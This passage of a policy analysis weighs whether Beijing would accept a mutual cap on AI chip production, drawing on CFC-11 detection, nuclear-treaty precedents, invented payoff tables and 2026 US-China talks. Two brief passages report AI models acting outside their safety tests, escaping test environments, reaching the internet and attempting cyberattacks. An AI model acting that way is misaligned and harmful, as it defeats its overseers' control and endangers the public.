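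Inspections depend on political relations. The United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START, a later nuclear treaty, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty after invading Ukraine. A chip agreement would need a rule for when inspectors lose access. If factories had to stop making AI chips until the inspectors returned, neither side could gain by shutting them out.

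### The banned gas from eastern China

Outsiders have previously caught factories in China breaking an international production ban, without any right to inspect them. The factories were making CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas used in insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to stop producing it, with a 2010 deadline for developing countries. The protocol relies on governments to report their own production, and they were reporting almost none.

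From about 2012, the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell only half as fast as before, though it should have kept falling steadily as old foam and refrigerators released the last of it. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues noticed the slowdown in measurements from remote stations around the world. They spent several years ruling out causes such as changes in winds or faster demolition of old buildings. In May 2018 they reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

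In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than legal substitutes. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and on Hateruma, a Japanese island, had been recording bursts of the gas when the wind blew from China. Matt Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced the bursts using weather models, and reported in May 2019 that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, and the stations were too far from other regions to locate the rest.

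Chinese officials at first questioned the scale of the problem, but they inspected more than a thousand companies, shut down illegal producers and began building their own monitoring network. In 2021 two more papers in *Nature* showed that by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise, and that eastern China's emissions had dropped sharply. Outsiders had taken about six years to identify the region, and emissions fell within about two years of the first public report.

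Chip factories are easier to watch in several ways than the small producers that made the illegal CFC-11. Those producers could operate in a shed, and the foam makers who bought from them were scattered across the country. A 7-nanometre-class factory costs billions of dollars and needs machines that only a few firms can make or maintain. Foreign suppliers and intelligence agencies know roughly where those machines are.

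Chips are harder to detect than CFC-11 because they leave no trace in the air. Chip factories do release fluorinated gases, and monitoring stations can measure some of them, but factories for solar panels and display screens release them too. Air samples also could not show whether a factory was making Ascend AI chips or phone processors. An undeclared chip keeps working for years after the factory stops production, whereas a CFC-11 producer does no further damage once it stops selling the gas.

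Beijing would also have less interest in enforcing a chip cap than it had in stopping CFC-11 production. The CFC-11 producers were minor private businesses breaking Chinese law, and the government lost little by closing them. SMIC is partly state-owned, and Beijing treats its output as a national priority. If SMIC exceeded a quota, it would probably have the government's approval, and a report in *Nature* would not be enough to stop it.

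## Does Beijing gain more from accepting a limit or from expanding?

Beijing would gain more from expanding if other countries capped their AI chip output regardless of what China did. If they would cap it only if China did too, accepting a limit is probably better for Beijing, because refusing would leave China competing without limits against countries that make about 20 times as much AI computing power a year. Chinese policy is to expand as fast as possible, but no government has offered Beijing a mutual limit, so that policy is weak evidence of how it would respond to one.

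### The two situations in numbers

Suppose leading the world in the most powerful AI is worth 100 to Beijing, and coming a distant second is worth 0. A catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system that then does enormous harm, is worth −100. A deal that starts China on a small quota and raises it to parity over ten years is worth 40. These values and the odds in the next table are invented.

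| | Odds that China takes the lead | Odds of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts a limit | – | 5% |
| Others cap, China expands | 60% | 10% |
| Nobody caps | 10% | 20% |

China's odds of taking the lead roughly follow the earlier catch-up estimates. In those estimates, China would need about seven years to match everyone else's stock of chips under a cap that excluded it, and would fall further behind without any cap.

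An open race is then worth 0.8 × (0.1 × 100) − 0.2 × 100 = −12 to Beijing. Expanding while the others hold back is worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 100) − 0.1 × 100 = 44 to it. Accepting the deal is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 100 = 33.

| | Beijing accepts a limit | Beijing expands |
|---|---|---|
| Others cap whatever Beijing does | 33 | 44 |
| Others cap only if Beijing does | 33 | −12 |

Beijing might not know whether other countries would cap production without it. If it thought the probability was u, expanding would be worth 44u − 12(1 − u), while accepting a limit would be worth 33. With these numbers, Beijing should refuse only if it is more than about 80 percent sure that the others would cap anyway. That confidence would be hard to justify, since legislators elsewhere would probably drop the cap once they saw China catching up, and the race would resume.

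The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the leaders' summit in September 2026 that a US-China arrangement needs mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. The bottom row shows how this applies to a chip production cap. Beijing has to believe only that the others would race if it refused, which is easy to believe because they are racing now, and that inspectors would catch the others if they cheated.

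### What would change the answer

Accepting beats an open race when the deal's value V satisfies

V > [100 × p × (1 − c) − 100 × (c − d)] ÷ (1 − d)

where p is the chance that China wins the race, c the chance of a catastrophe in the race and d the chance of one under the deal. The next table gives the lowest V that Beijing should accept, assuming that a deal cuts the risk of catastrophe to a quarter.

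| Odds of overtaking | No catastrophe risk | 10% risk in a race | 20% risk in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | Any deal worth more than 0 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 38 | 26 |

Suppose the quota rules described earlier have these values to Beijing on this scale: 50 for equal quotas, 40 for convergence over ten years, 15 for shares of installed stock and 10 for shares of present output. A government that thought it had a 10 percent chance of winning the race would accept nearly any of them, even if it saw no risk of catastrophe. At 30 percent, it would accept convergence in every column, but would accept shares of stock only if it thought the risk of catastrophe in a race was near 20 percent. At 50 percent, a government that saw no risk of catastrophe would be indifferent between racing and equal quotas, the rule most favorable to it.

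Estimates of China's odds against the United States in AI depend on whether one counts chips or compares models. Feith's testimony, published by the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million that American companies will make. Chinese commentators prefer to compare models. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found a 2.7 percent gap in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models. Benchmarks probably understate the gap, because American companies keep stronger models unreleased. But an official who read only the 2.7 percent figure could reasonably think that China had a good chance.

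Second place may also be worth more than the zero assumed here. China already gains influence by giving its models away. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping used the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September to propose a China-led open-source AI network for developing economies. If a close second place were worth 30, a government that saw a 10 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe would need a deal worth at least 15, instead of accepting any deal.

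The comparison also assumes that chips determine who wins the race. If better methods matter more and spread quickly between countries, China loses less by racing with few chips, but it also gives up less by accepting a cap. Its choice would then depend more on factors the table leaves out, such as having to let foreign inspectors into SMIC.

### Plans and money for self-reliance

The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, which its Central Committee adopted in October 2025, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in a list of technologies that begins with integrated circuits. They also call for a larger supply of computing power and, in the same passage, stronger governance of AI. A production cap signed before 2030 would contradict the aims for chips and computing power. But the party was planning for conditions in which the United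 States was tightening export controls and building data centres as fast as it could. Expanding is the right response to those conditions whatever Beijing thinks of a mutual cap, and a larger industry would strengthen China's claim to a larger quota in any later talks.

A National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, launched in late 2025, backs the plan. It is meant to mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan for chips, AI and other "hard tech" over fifteen to twenty years, about three times as much as the third national chip fund, according to *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in *American Affairs*. Officials have been slow to pay out the third chip fund because earlier corruption scandals made them cautious, so the announced sums are a better guide to Beijing's intentions than to its current spending.

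Huawei has the strongest political support in the industry. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees chip policy with the state planning commission, and the essay describes both as backing a strategy centred on Huawei, with Xi Jinping's support. Huawei's network includes around 2,000 companies, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, aims for roughly 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028. The industry ministry, which supervises the national chip fund, and SMIC's long-standing suppliers resent Huawei's influence. A cap on AI chips would therefore do the most damage to the company with influence over the officials who would decide whether to accept it. Chipmakers that depend on phone and car chips have much less to lose and might not object.

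### Turning away Nvidia's chips

Beijing gave the clearest sign of its priorities in January 2026, when Washington allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 and Chinese customs officers received instructions to block it (Jordamøn 2026, *Two Can Play at That Game*). The American rule required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, so no sale could satisfy both governments. In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. Meanwhile, Shanghai and other cities were requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers.

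By blocking the H200, Beijing gave up a quick gain in computing power to protect demand for Huawei's chips. It seems to value the ability to make AI chips more than having many of them this year. A production cap would limit that ability, and if the United States relaxed its chip sales rules in return, it would be offering something Beijing has already refused.

Beijing may want both independence and computing power. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) describes Beijing investing in domestic factories while Chinese companies keep using the best American chips they can get. Officials told AI labs to run finished models on Chinese chips, but they were considering H200 imports for advanced research. ByteDance and Alibaba were training models on American chips in other countries' data centres. If so, a deal that offered some independence and some computing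 power would have a chance.

Lifting US controls could be worth something to Beijing as part of a bargain, but it would not by itself make China stop building factories. The controls probably started China's self-reliance drive, or at least sped it up enormously. Rhodium Group wrote in 2025 that they had "turbocharged" it, and *Innovation under Pressure* argues that without them Chinese factories would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools. But few people expect lifting the controls to reverse the drive. Bresnick points out that Beijing knows Washington could cut off supplies again at any time, so a pause in the controls would not change its plans. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, told the Global Times reporter Ma in November that substitution was "an unstoppable trend" whether the controls tightened or eased.

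### Phones, factories and the army

China exported $341 billion worth of integrated circuits in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Little of this trade is in AI chips, and a cap with a sensible threshold would not affect the rest. Beijing therefore has a reason to insist on a narrow definition of an AI chip, but protecting these exports is a poor reason to reject a limit.

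Chinese companies that want to use AI would be harder to protect from a cap. If a worldwide cap based quotas on each country's installed stock of AI chips, China's quota would cover only about a third of the chips its companies want to buy each year. Imports could not easily fill the gap, because factories elsewhere would be under the same cap. Beijing's programme to spread AI through the whole economy would slow, though AI adoption would slow in other countries too.

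The People's Liberation Army could probably get the AI chips it needs from even a modest quota, which weakens the military case for expansion. Bresnick describes a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where he works, of thousands of the army's procurement documents. The army wants AI for drone swarms, for tracking submarines and satellites, and for systems that help commanders decide quickly, partly to make up for an inexperienced officer corps. Many of the requests are for small sums on short timelines, and several uses, such as recognising targets in images, do not need advanced chips. Officers would be more likely to object to the inspectors, and to any rule that gave the American armed forces access to nine times as much computing power.

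### What Chinese officials and experts say

Beijing's public response to proposals for a slowdown has been hostile. In September 2026, after Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest and called for open and inclusive AI development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Amodei's essay had also urged Washington to keep its chip controls and described a Chinese lead as a grave danger, so Guo was responding to a proposal to slow China in particular and was not asked about an equal limit.

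The experts whom Qi interviewed for Global Times read the American debate the same way. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that leading companies call for a slowdown when staying ahead gets harder, and that "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for firms that had invested heavily without gaining an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute, blamed zero-sum thinking in Washington and called for coordination among major economies. Comments by trade and telecoms specialists in a nationalist newspaper are a better guide to the approved line than to what Chinese leaders think in private. But their suspicion fits Beijing's incentives, because a limit that binds only China, or that others can quietly ignore, would be worse for Beijing than a race.

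Chinese officials do not deny that AI is dangerous. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI's development must be "always under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He also said the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", which sounds like a complaint about export controls. In November 2024, he and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement did not require either country to give up any chips.

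Some Chinese fears about AI are specifically about American AI. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that a top security official published an essay the day before Guo spoke, accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Someone with that worry would see a cap on American and Taiwanese output as a benefit even if AI never ran out of control.

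Chinese academics close to the government talk about loss of control more openly. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University listed shared risks including AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control over AI agents. He proposed regular contact between officials and technical experts, and agreement on which incidents each side must report. His colleague Zhou Bo wanted a crisis line with clear rules for when to use it and, if possible, common rules. Neither proposed limiting computing power.

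A few leading scientists go further. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua whom Xi praised in a public letter in 2024, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, also signed it. In March 2024, Yao joined Chinese and foreign scientists in Beijing to propose "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. These statements show that a Chinese scientist can back a halt to the most dangerous work without losing official favour. But neither statement mentions chip factories, and a scientist who wants a ban on superintelligence might still want China to have more computing power for other uses.

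Accidents could bring officials closer to the scientists. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, suggest that Beijing's rejection probably reflects geopolitics more than a permanent position, and that it may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that acted outside the limits of their safety tests in 2026, alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That incident is one such sign, but it has not visibly changed Beijing's position. In the table above, though, raising the catastrophe risk from zero to 20 percent lowers what Beijing would need in order to accept a cap by more than 20 points when China's odds of winning are 30 or 50 percent, which is more than most changes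 in the quota could achieve.

### What a mutual limit would stop

China's main gain from a cap would be that other countries made fewer chips. If output outside China kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, it would rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 360 million in 2029. Chinese output would rise from 1.1 million to 8.8 million if it doubled every year. A freeze at 2026 levels would therefore cut 2029 output by 7.7 million H100-equivalents in China and 336 million elsewhere, or about 44 for every one China gave up. Physical limits may well keep output elsewhere below 360 million, but even if it only doubled each year, the ratio would be 21 to 1.

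A freeze would also hold China's share of the world's chips roughly where it is, while a race would cut it. Beijing may therefore do best to accept a limit early, before its rivals pull further ahead. Chinese planners who expect to have their own EUV machines and ample memory in the 2030s would prefer to wait, but waiting makes sense only if the race is still open then. If AI systems begin to improve themselves within a few years, as several forecasters now expect, chips that China makes in 2035 will come too late to affect the outcome.

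Relief from export controls would make a deal more valuable to Beijing, but how much depends on the kind of relief. American AI chips look like a weak incentive after the H200 episode. Chipmaking tools and servicing would be worth more, because SMIC could use better machines to make phone processors even while its AI output stayed under a cap. Washington would hesitate to offer them because a factory with better tools could make more AI chips if the agreement ended.

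### Refusing to be second for good

Salib and Goldstein make the strongest claim about which deals China would reject. They expect it to refuse any that leaves it permanently second. They wrote in October 2026, after three American AI companies had called for a slower pace, and concluded that Washington should be ready to throttle China's AI and to drop that threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown.

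Beijing would not obviously gain more by refusing a cap, because refusing would leave China second in an open race, probably by a wider margin than under the cap. Beijing could still have good reasons to refuse. A race keeps some chance of winning, and that chance may look larger to Beijing the longer the race lasts. Signing, unlike falling behind, would also require the Communist Party to explain to its own public why it had agreed to be weaker. And a fixed ratio could affect other negotiations, from trade to Taiwan.

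The argument depends heavily on the word "permanently". Neither a pause of five or ten years nor a quota that rose to parity would make any country's position permanent. In the earlier table, a deal that converges is worth 40 and one based on shares of present output is worth 10, mostly because of how the deals end. If Salib and Goldstein are right, Beijing is least likely to sign the unequal quotas that Washington could most easily defend at home, even though they may be better for China than a race.

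### How China has treated nuclear limits

China has faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons, of which it has far fewer than the United States or Russia. Its response has depended fairly clearly on the type of limit.

China has refused to negotiate over numbers of warheads. When the Trump administration pressed it to join talks with Russia in 2019 and 2020, China had about 300 warheads, while the other two countries had several thousand each. A senior Chinese arms-control official said that China would gladly take part if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew it would not. Beijing has since held that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. China had about 600 warheads by 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2024 China suspended its preliminary arms-control discussions with Washington because of American arms sales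 to Taiwan.

China accepted a ban on nuclear tests that applied equally to everyone. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 1996, after carrying out 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. China kept testing during the negotiations, after Washington and Moscow had stopped, and finished a series for smaller warheads less than two months before signing. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. China has not openly tested since signing, though American officials have accused it of small secret tests, which Beijing denies.

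The closest parallel to a chip production freeze is a proposed treaty that would ban producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for bombs but leave existing stocks alone. China has about 3 tonnes of plutonium for weapons and the United States about 38. Beijing supports negotiating the treaty in principle. For several years around 2000 it insisted on linking the talks to a ban on weapons in space, and since 2009 Pakistan has been the main country blocking the talks. China apparently stopped making bomb material by about 1990, but it is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that has never publicly declared a moratorium. It stopped publishing reports on its civilian plutonium after 2017, and it has been building two reactors in Fujian that could produce more plutonium.

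Going by that record, Beijing would probably welcome talks on a chip freeze, avoid committing to one while its stock of chips was small, and keep its factories' output hard to see. It would be more willing to accept a rule that was the same for everyone, especially after finishing the programme it cared most about. For chips, that point might come when SMIC and CXMT could supply China's basic needs without foreign help.

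The comparison with nuclear warheads may mislead. A few hundred warheads that would survive an attack can deter a country with thousands, so China could tolerate a large American lead and gained little from stopping it. Nobody knows of a number of AI chips that is enough in this sense. If more computing power brings superintelligence sooner, a rival's next hundred million chips could be decisive, and Beijing would have a reason to stop them that it never had with warheads. Being held to a tenth of the American stock would also worry it more. Which concern weighs more depends on whether China's leaders come to believe that superintelligence is near, and their public statements give little sign that they do.

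## What could move Beijing to accept a limit?

Washington could push Beijing to prefer a cap over an open race by threatening to make the race harder for China and offering concessions in return for a cap. Threatening tighter controls while offering relief that Washington could take back if China cheated has the best chance of working, but nobody has tried it. In 2026 the two governments talked about AI accidents and military AI, and no official on either side appears to have brought up a limit on chip production.

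### The threat of throttling

Salib and Goldstein propose threatening to throttle China's AI development, which would work by lowering China's chance of winning a race. In the invented numbers used earlier, a government that saw a 30 percent chance of overtaking the United States and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would need a deal worth at least 20 points. If tighter controls cut its chance to 10 percent, it would accept a deal worth 2 points. Quotas based on shares of installed stock, worth 15 points, would then be enough, as would quotas based on shares of present output, worth 10.

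Beijing would also have to believe that the pressure would stop once it signed. A promise to stop is harder to make credible, because many supporters of export controls want them with or without a deal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Congress could weaken the promise further by writing chip bans into the annual defence law, because a president could then lift them as part of a deal only if the law allowed waivers.

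The main objection is that China can respond to a threat with one of its own. In 2025 Washington extended its blacklist to unlisted subsidiaries of listed firms, and Beijing restricted rare-earth exports. Both governments suspended their measures on 30 October 2025, which gave each side roughly what it had before. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls this a freeze-for-freeze agreement. A throttling threat could end the same way, with both governments backing down and no cap in place.

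### The rule on overseas data centres

The latest American controls give some idea of how much pressure hurts. Chinese AI companies could not easily buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to future shipments.

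The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling, but it exempts American companies that report their shipments. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), foundries and packaging firms now have fewer ways to show that a chip made for an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI chip. That should make it harder to repeat the orders that Sophgo placed with TSMC on Huawei's behalf.

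The rule does not cut Chinese companies off completely. The department will consider licences case by case, and it exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by Goujon and Reynolds, estimates how much the US lead in computing power would grow if Washington strictly enforced the remote-access rule, stopped chip smuggling and withdrew its licences for the H200. Installed computing power in the United States would go from six times what Chinese firms can use to twelve times in 2027.

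Chinese companies would feel this pressure, but it is less clear that the government would give anything up to relieve it. Beijing turned away the H200s Washington offered in order to protect demand for Huawei's chips, and firms that lose their rented Nvidia chips will want more of Huawei's Ascends. But Beijing had also told companies to keep Nvidia chips for their overseas operations, so the new rule takes away chips it wanted them to have.

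China protested the US chip export rule but went ahead with the planned summit. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The next day Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Their meeting left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. This level of pressure has not ended the talks or won a concession, but the rule has been in force for only a few weeks.

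Case-by-case licensing suits a bargain because officials can approve more or fewer licences without asking Congress. They could loosen the rule gradually as China carried out its side of an agreement.

### Withholding tools and servicing

A threat to cut off chipmaking tools would be more directly relevant to a production cap, because it would affect the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT rather than the companies that rent chips. McGuire and the sponsors of the MATCH Act propose imposing the cut-off, rather than threatening it, to hold China back for as long as possible. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan also called for stronger controls on chipmaking equipment and its key subsystems, and for pressing allies not to supply what the US withholds. Feith said in testimony published by the Hudson Institute that these policies had not yet been carried out.

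The cut-off gives Washington more bargaining power as a threat than it would if carried out. Once ASML's engineers had left, Chinese firms would begin learning to service the machines themselves, and Washington would have little more to threaten. Output might not fall for a year or more, so Beijing would also have time to see how well its factories coped before deciding whether to negotiate. Even if Washington never carries out the threat, it will weaken as Chinese toolmakers improve. Controls on subsystems could slow that loss of leverage, since Aishengna depends on Japanese components for its lithography machines.

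The United States cannot make this threat alone unless it forces its own rules on the Netherlands, because ASML needs only Dutch permission for much of the work. Several European governments have just objected to Washington doing that. But a deal would appeal to them more than a ban. If Beijing accepted a cap and inspections, ASML would keep its Chinese service contracts and might sell more machines for ordinary chips. The Dutch government might therefore support a temporary threat that it would reject as a permanent policy.

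### Relief in return for a cap

Relief from controls is the other half of Salib and Goldstein's bargain. People who favour both export controls and a pause likewise argue that governments disarm as part of a treaty and not before it. What to offer is harder. If China left the agreement, whatever Washington and its allies had already delivered would help China build up, so the safest concessions are the ones they can take back:

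| Possible relief | How quickly they could withdraw it |
|---|---|
| Rented computing power in foreign data centres | Within days |
| Servicing and parts for existing machines | At once, though output might fall only after a year or more |
| Licences for chip-design software | At once for updates, but installed copies might keep working |
| Finished AI chips | Not at all, though most would be out of date in about five years |
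| Chipmaking machines | Not at all, and they last for decades |

For the same reason, Beijing would value the items at the bottom of the table most. A deal would probably have to include some machines for making ordinary chips, with inspectors checking that SMIC did not move them to Ascend lines.

China's main objection is that Washington might take the relief back without cause. The 2015 nuclear agreement is a discouraging precedent because Iran also accepted a production cap in exchange for relief. Iran cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to about 5,000, limited its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and admitted inspectors, who repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored U.S. sanctions. From mid-2019, Iran exceeded the limits step by step.

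China is much stronger than Iran and could retaliate, so abandoning a deal would do more harm to the United States. Negotiators could also arrange for several governments to provide the relief from export controls. If Dutch and Japanese licences made up a large part of it, a new American president could not cancel the whole package with one order. Beijing could also keep its factories intact under the cap, as Iran kept most of its centrifuges in storage. This would reassure China, but it would worry other governments.

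### Foreign chips under monitoring

China could make fewer AI chips and get some of its computing power from abroad instead. In Rhodium Group's more permissive scenario, Chinese companies would rent American chips from the large American cloud companies. Washington could see who was using the chips and switch them off if China broke the agreement. The scenario is a trade arrangement without a production cap, but negotiators could add one.

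Replacing China's lost production need not take many foreign chips. Under the cap of 7 million H100-equivalents a year discussed earlier, a quota based on shares of present output would give China 0.3 million a year, down from the 1.1 million its factories make now. Foreign suppliers would have to provide the other 0.8 million, about 12 percent of everyone else's quota of 6.7 million. American companies would resent giving up that much while their own supply was shrinking.

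Some American politicians have supported limited sales for a different reason, to keep China dependent. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked whether Washington should force China "to create their own capabilities faster" or sell it second-level chips, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed combining the rolling limit on chip quality described earlier with a ceiling on China's total AI computing power of 10 percent of America's, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. By Bogaart and colleagues' figures, China is already at about 14 percent, so Moolenaar's ceiling would require it to fall further behind, and Beijing would have little reason to agree.

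The larger objection is that Beijing has already turned down foreign chips. In May 2026 the Commerce Department approved sales of powerful American chips to Chinese technology companies. A security expert quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* thought the decision would help China at America's expense. Six months later Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 from Chinese buyers who were trying to build up their own industry. Beijing might accept rented chips to supplement its domestic industry, but probably not to replace it.

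### A share in running the agreement

Scher and colleagues propose giving China a joint leading role and a veto, which would protect it from later cuts to its quota. Beijing also seems to want such a role for its own sake. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai.

Washington itself objects to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote in September that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump repeated the point in Shenzhen, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

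A body with only two members might avoid the objection. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission to settle complaints about their missile treaties in private, and it worked without giving any international organisation power over either country. Washington and Beijing now have a joint Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November and has a working group on farm goods due to meet soon. A chip commission could take the same form, with a separate arrangement for Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, though those governments would have to accept limits that two larger powers had negotiated without them.

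### Do export controls help or hurt a deal?

The argument that controls help is that they give Washington bargaining power. China has little reason to accept a limit if it has a good chance of winning, so Washington should keep its advantage until it can trade it for something. Lifting the controls now would not erase the resentment they have caused. Amodei goes further. He thinks the United States can safely slow its own development only if controls also slow China.

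Opponents of the controls argue that they created much of the industry that a cap would now have to restrain. Steinfeld (2025) warns in a law journal that the controls push Chinese companies and officials to invest in domestic technology, including in directions the United States may be unable to control. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Critics also doubt that a lack of American leverage is what prevents a deal. The Biden administration did not impose the controls to win a mutual pause, so Beijing has no reason to see them as an opening offer. Each new restriction also makes later American promises harder to believe.

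Rhodium Group's estimates allow a rough test. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with what Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad, under two American policies and with weak or strong growth in Chinese chip production:

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese growth | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
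| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is entirely right, strict controls guarantee strong Chinese growth and a looser policy guarantees weak growth. Even then, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and strict controls give the United States a much larger lead in 2027. By this measure, Washington keeps its lead even if controls backfire.

The two outcomes differ greatly for a production cap, though. Under the looser policy, much of China's computing power would be in data centres that American companies run, and Washington could turn it off. Under strict controls, it would come from SMIC and CXMT, which answer only to Beijing. A cap would have to restrain a larger industry, and Washington would have less to threaten or offer.

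How much this matters depends on whether looser controls would still slow China's factories. They probably would have in 2022, when Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips and SMIC's customers had better choices, but they probably would not now, because Beijing itself blocks the chips. Controls on tools, unlike controls on chips, slow the factories directly, though they also encourage China to replace what it has lost. On balance, controls seem to help a deal at present, tool controls most of all, but only for a few years. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the United States' advantage is surest in 2027. After that, the gap depends mainly on how fast Chinese factories grow.

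### What the two governments discussed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington Times noted after the May summit that Trump had brought a dozen American chief executives and that a breakthrough on Nvidia sales seemed possible, though policies on both sides still blocked the trade. Together, the first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

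In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI, after unreleased models had broken out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Trump rejected the idea. Bessent's talks with Chinese officials before the state visit focused on a narrower goal, a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American side proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, and left out chip controls. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

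The two presidents then agreed to set up the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The name does not imply a focus on superintelligence, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its official term for all AI, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the agreement as a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House did not define an incident. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The next round was due in November, but it is unclear whether officials held it separately from the Shenzhen summit.

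By Bessent's account, the presidents agreed at Shenzhen that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes beyond the 2024 understanding between Xi and Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it includes no way to verify compliance and doesn't require either side to give up any computing power. The leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

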